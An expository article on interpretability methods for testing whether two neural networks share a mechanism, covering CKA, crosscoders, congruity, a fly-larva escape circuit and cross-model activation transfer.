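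They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. When they removed one transistor at a time, they found some whose loss stopped one game but not the other two. These transistors are part of simple general operations that one game happens to depend on in a way the others do not, so calling one the "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

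The analogy has weaknesses. Engineers designed the chip with few kinds of parts, a central clock and little tolerance for damage, while brains have many cell types and often keep working after losing some cells. Kyllmann and Keesey call comparisons between neural and electronic circuits imperfect and often controversial, but they cite the study to argue that nobody could reverse-engineer such a chip without its wiring diagram. Their argument is compatible with the study's main result, since a wiring diagram can be necessary for understanding a chip without being sufficient.

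The choice of behaviours is another weakness. A game is a long program, while the chip itself carries out single instructions such as adding two numbers. Someone who tested how each transistor affects single instructions would probably have learned much more from the same data. Jonas and Kording's result may therefore reflect questions asked at the wrong level more than the limits of complete data. Even so, complete data do not supply the right questions, and nobody knows in advance which of a brain's behaviours correspond to the chip's instructions.

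The analogy fits AI models better in some respects. Researchers can read a model's full state, rerun it exactly and remove any part, as they can with the chip. But the model has no designer who knows what its parts do, and its backup components can hide the effect of a removal. A component whose removal harms one task may not be specific to that task, as with the Donkey Kong transistors, so researchers need to know what it computes before they name it after the task. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods of analysis on systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers can do this with transformers compiled from a known program. Miller and colleagues used such transformers to test measures of faithfulness.

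## Testing whether two models share a mechanism

Someone who reports that two models "do the same thing" may be making any of four claims, which usually become harder to establish from first to last:

1. The models give the same outputs.
2. Their representations are similar, so a simple rule translates one model's internal activity into the other's.
3. Their circuits match, so corresponding components and connections produce the behaviour.
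4. They use the same algorithm, so they calculate the same intermediate quantities and combine them in the same way.

A few tiny networks show that each claim can hold without the next. Networks A and B receive two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are 0 or 1, and have to output 1 if exactly one input is 1. Each has two hidden units:

$$\text{A:}\quad p=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\quad q=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1),\quad y=p-2q$$

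$$\text{B:}\quad u=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad v=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad y=u+v$$

| Inputs | A's hidden units (p, q) | B's hidden units (u, v) | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically, but their representations differ. A's hidden units have the same activity for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) but distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), while B's do the reverse. No rule can therefore translate either network's hidden activity into the other's.

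Now suppose two larger networks, C and D, each have all four hidden units. C's output uses only $p$ and $q$, while D's uses only $u$ and $v$. Their hidden activity is identical, but different units produce the answer, so their circuits don't match.

A and B also show that two models can have the same wiring but use different algorithms. In both, two inputs connect to two hidden units, which connect to the output, and only the weights differ. A counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two, while B detects either input without the other.

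Each of the four claims needs its own test because they do not form a strict hierarchy. A and B, for example, have matching circuits but dissimilar representations. Similarly, in the Pythia models, the algorithm for indirect-object identification (IOI) stayed much the same during training, while the attention heads that carried out its steps changed.

### Comparing representations

The simplest test of similar representations is to run both models on the same inputs, fit a linear map that predicts one model's activity from the other's, and measure how well it predicts new inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitting. It measures how similar each pair of inputs looks to one model, does the same for the other model, and compares the two sets of similarities. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activity, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, the linear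 version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the units or rotating the coordinates does not change it, so the researcher doesn't have to match units first. The score is 0.04 between networks A and B, and 1 between C and D.

CKA doesn't account for which activity a model uses, so C and D get a perfect score. This can also make the score too low. If we add a third hidden unit to A that has the value $10x_1$ and doesn't affect the output, A still computes the same answer in the same way, but its CKA with the original A is only 0.51. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can agree exactly in the function they compute and in the essential part of their representation without having a CKA near 1.

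Chance can also produce a high score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected from unrelated activity grows with the ratio of a layer's width $d$ to the number of inputs $n$. For two layers of independent random noise, it is about $d/(n+d)$. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so noise of that width would score about 0.79 on 200 sentences. Activity in real models varies in fewer independent ways than noise, which usually lowers the chance score, but wider models still score higher by chance.

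Deep models have a similar advantage if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues propose a null model as a remedy. They repeatedly shuffle one model's inputs so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity above a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If the original analysis picked the best pair of layers, each shuffled analysis does too. They used this method to test the hypothesis that models' representations converge as the models grow, even between image models and text models. The convergence largely disappeared on global measures such as CKA. The representations still matched in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, but not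 in how far apart those inputs were.

The CKA estimate also depends on the formula used. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that the standard estimate rose when the team added noise or shuffled the correspondence between inputs, and recommends a corrected version. But *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that one popular estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample few inputs and few neurons, as they usually do in brain recordings.

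### One dictionary for two models

A single score does not show which features two models share. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for chat. The crosscoder reconstructs the two models' activity as

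$$\hat{\mathbf h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}+\mathbf b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}+\mathbf b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature $j$ has the same activity level, $f_j$, in both models but a separate direction in each. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers had interpreted these "chat-only" features as concepts the model learned during fine-tuning.

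Minder and colleagues found that many of them are artefacts of training. The original crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty of $f_j(\lVert\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$ for each feature, to keep few features active. This penalty can produce artefacts in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero. As a simplified example, suppose a feature contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activity, and training minimises $(c-d)^2+\lambda d$ over the direction's length $d \ge 0$. The minimum is at $d=\max(0,\,c-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 0.9 in the chat model becomes 0.7, while a contribution of 0.15 in the base model becomes zero. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model, although both models have it.

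In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with activity $f$ and directions of length 1 adds $f(1+1)=2f$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activity add $f+f$, the same total, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. The team found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

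To detect both problems, the team calculated how strongly each feature's chat direction was present in the base model's activity, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder classed as chat-only failed this test. The team then trained a crosscoder that has no penalty on length and keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, with a fixed number of places for them. Splitting a concept into two features uses up two of those places, and most of this crosscoder's chat-only features were genuine.

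They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the base model's activity at a middle layer, added a set of chat-specific features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the new crosscoder's features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the important features of the original crosscoder.

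Over full responses, however, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap, and the activity that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more. A concept could therefore be present in the model but missing from the dictionary. The method also cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different text.

To compare models with different architectures, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides features into three blocks, one for each model and one shared. This guarantees that a feature in one model's block contributes nothing to the other model's reconstruction, but a concept that both models have could presumably still end up in each model's own block. Even a feature correctly placed in the shared block is evidence only of similar representations, because the two models may compute and use it differently.

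### Congruity

Sun and Toneva aim at the last of the four claims, but without first working out what either algorithm is. They call two models interpretively equivalent if they implement the same algorithm at a chosen level of description. As Méloux and colleagues showed, one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can have many circuits, so comparing a single circuit from each model could mislead. Sun and Toneva therefore compare families of variants:

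1. Find the components of each model that don't affect the task.
2. Alter those components to make variants. These should still use the original algorithm, since the alterations leave the circuit alone.
3. Take two variants of model 1 and one of model 2. Score a point if the first variant's representations are at least as close to those of the other variant of model 1 as to those of model 2's.
4. Do the same with the models' roles exchanged.
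5. Repeat $n$ times and add up the points, $s$.

The distance in steps 3 and 4 is the error of the best linear map from one set of representations to the other, taking the worse of the two directions. The final score, called congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the two families have indistinguishable representations, each test should yield a point in about half the repetitions, so $s/n$ is about 1 and congruity is near 1. If a variant is always closest to its own family, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. With ten repetitions, for example, 9 points from one test and 8 from the other give a congruity of $1-|1.7-1|=0.3$.

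Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of it with two to six layers, constraining them to respond to interventions as the original algorithm would. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

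Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between different algorithms. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the duplicate-finding algorithms. The score therefore distinguished algorithms with identical behaviour and reflected how closely algorithms were related.

The formula can give a perfect score to two families that are easy to tell apart, though. Suppose the variants of model 1 lie close together, and those of model 2 are scattered widely around them. Model 1's variants always score a point and model 2's never do, so $s/n$ is 1 and congruity is 1. This could easily happen in spaces with many dimensions, where two random points on a sphere are usually about 1.4 times as far from each other as from its centre. Reporting the two tests separately would reveal the problem.

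### GPT-2 and Pythia on the IOI task

Sun and Toneva then applied congruity to indirect-object identification, where they knew what result to expect because the GPT-2 and Pythia circuits were known to differ. For each model, they made ten variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the published circuit with the outputs those heads would have produced if the two names were swapped. They then compared the variants' representations on 200 sentences.

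Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Scores within families were high even when the models differed greatly in size, so size alone does not explain the contrast. But two pairs from different families had raised scores, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the Name Mover Heads in these models may have similar representations. Unequal scatter among the variants, as in the example above, could also explain the raised scores.

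The score of 0.13 agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but it is weaker evidence of different algorithms than the calibration suggests. The variants in the calibration were separately trained models with different architectures, whereas all ten variants of a model in this task share its weights and differ only in a few altered heads. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their representations dissimilar even if they used the same algorithm. A better control would be two unrelated families that demonstrably use the same algorithm, or two models in one family that use different algorithms.

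Another of their experiments suggests that using the same model on both sides of a comparison raises the congruity score. Within GPT-2, they compared next-word prediction with naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48, compared with 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia on a single task.

The method also depends on circuit discovery to determine which components may change. If the circuit leaves out a component that the model needs, the variants will disturb the mechanism they are supposed to preserve. If it includes too many components, the variants of each model will be almost identical. Each variant will then nearly always be closest to its own family, and two models with the same algorithm will appear to differ.

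Sun and Toneva reply that they need only a set of individually unimportant components, which is much easier to find than a minimal circuit. That reduces the computation needed, but components can matter together even if none matters alone. For example, a search that tests one head at a time could class GPT-2 small's Backup Name Mover Heads as safe to alter.

Their theorems make a related limitation explicit. In simplified form, the distance between two algorithms satisfies

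$$d(A_1,A_2)\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' representations and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much implementations of each algorithm can differ among themselves. If the description of an algorithm is so loose that very different circuits satisfy it, $\kappa$ is large, and even identical representations guarantee little.

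### A test of an escape circuit in flies

Biologists can test a suspected difference between species more directly, by activating or silencing homologous neurons. For example, fly larvae sometimes escape harmful stimuli by rolling, and larvae of *Drosophila santomea* roll more readily than those of its close relative *D. melanogaster*. To find out why, researchers imaged the nerve cord of *D. santomea* with an electron microscope and traced the partners of mdIV, a sensory neuron that detects harmful stimuli. In both species, mdIV connects to the neuron Basin-2, which *D. melanogaster* needs for rolling. In *D. santomea*, they identified two additional partners, including Basin-1.

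This suggested that *D. santomea* rolls more because harmful stimuli also activate Basin-1. To test the idea, the team activated Basin-1 and Basin-2 together in *D. melanogaster*, mimicking the activity that *D. santomea*'s wiring would produce. The larvae became more likely to roll.

The experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect in *D. melanogaster*. The evidence would be more convincing if silencing Basin-1 in *D. santomea* also reduced rolling to the level seen in *D. melanogaster*. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* reports that activating all four Basin types makes *D. melanogaster* larvae roll, so activating more of the Basin neurons might promote rolling whatever the reason for the species difference. Activation also doesn't show that the additional connections are typical of *D. santomea*, a problem Alexander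 Bates raised in The Transmitter about comparisons of single connectomes.

### Moving activity between models

The equivalent test for AI models would be to take the activity that represents some quantity in one model, insert it into another, and see whether the second model's behaviour changes as predicted. Biologists can activate Basin-1 in either species because they know which cell it is. Independently trained models have no shared coordinates, so researchers must first learn a mapping from one model's activity to the other's.

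Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, did this for small networks that see between 1 and 20 items and then have to produce the same number of responses. If one network has counted three items and another seven, inserting the second network's count into the first should make the first produce seven responses. With layers of equal width, the swap is

$$h_1'=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big].$$

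$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ convert each network's activity $h$ into common coordinates, and $D$ selects the coordinates that carry the relevant information. The swap replaces only these coordinates in the first network. Training adjusts $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ so that swaps succeed within each network and in both directions between them, and the test uses new examples.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks trained from different seeds. These networks carry a running count from one item to the next. Swaps worked poorly between recurrent networks and transformers, although both performed the task almost perfectly. Earlier work had shown that the transformers recalculate the count at every step, so changing their stored activity at one step does not have the same effect as it does in a recurrent network. CKA did not reveal this difference and probably overstated how similar the networks were.

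Grant also compared these swaps with model stitching, in which a learned map replaces the second model's whole state with a translation of the first's. Stitching succeeded almost perfectly even when the map could carry only two dimensions of information, whereas the swaps needed about four. Stitching works as long as the map produces some state that triggers each right answer, even if the second model would not normally use that state. Grant notes that other researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained for notably different tasks.

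A flexible enough map could make almost any two systems appear to match. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can align practically any network with any algorithm. Limiting the map to rotations or other linear transformations, as Grant does, makes a match stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

A transfer can fail even when the representations are similar. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) learned a linear map from one layer of Pythia-160M to one layer of Pythia-410M. The translated activity had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own activity. They then inserted the translated activity into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that require several steps of reasoning.

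| Activity at the chosen layer of Pythia-410M | Responses containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Its own, unchanged | 8.8% |
| Its own, removed and reinserted | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a little translated activity | 9.3% |
| Translated activity only | 0.3% |
| Translated activity, rescaled to the normal size | 0.8% |
| Translated activity from the wrong question | 0.6% |

The small gain from adding translated activity could be due to chance, and replacing the model's own activity with translated activity destroyed performance even after rescaling. Reinserting the model's own activity did no harm, so the replacement procedure did not cause the loss. But the larger model could hardly answer the questions to begin with, so there was little competence to transfer. Translations from the right question also did not clearly do better than translations from the wrong one, so the cosine similarity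 of 0.97 may mostly reflect what all the model's activity has in common. The result is a good reason to be cautious about cosine similarity, but it does not show that the two models reason differently.

Some transfers between larger language models have worked. Grant fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps succeeded more often between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but two nontoxic models had no significant advantage over a mixed pair. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) translates one model's activity into another's, applies a change there that suppresses refusals, and translates the effect back. This method outperformed the alternatives tested in the paper. The result suggests that both models have a corresponding direction for refusal, but not that the same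 process determines when they refuse.

None of these studies makes such a swap between GPT-2 and Pythia on the IOI task, where it could test the algorithm one step at a time. In both families, S-Inhibition Heads signal which name occurs twice. A researcher could record this signal in GPT-2 on a sentence that repeats "Mary", translate it, and insert it into Pythia on a sentence that repeats "John". If the two models share this step, Pythia should answer "John" instead of "Mary". The researcher would have to derive the translation from sentences with other names, so that it could not memorise the answers, and use signals from the wrong sentences as a control. A similar swap between Negative Name Mover Heads should fail, because these heads have opposite effects in the two families.
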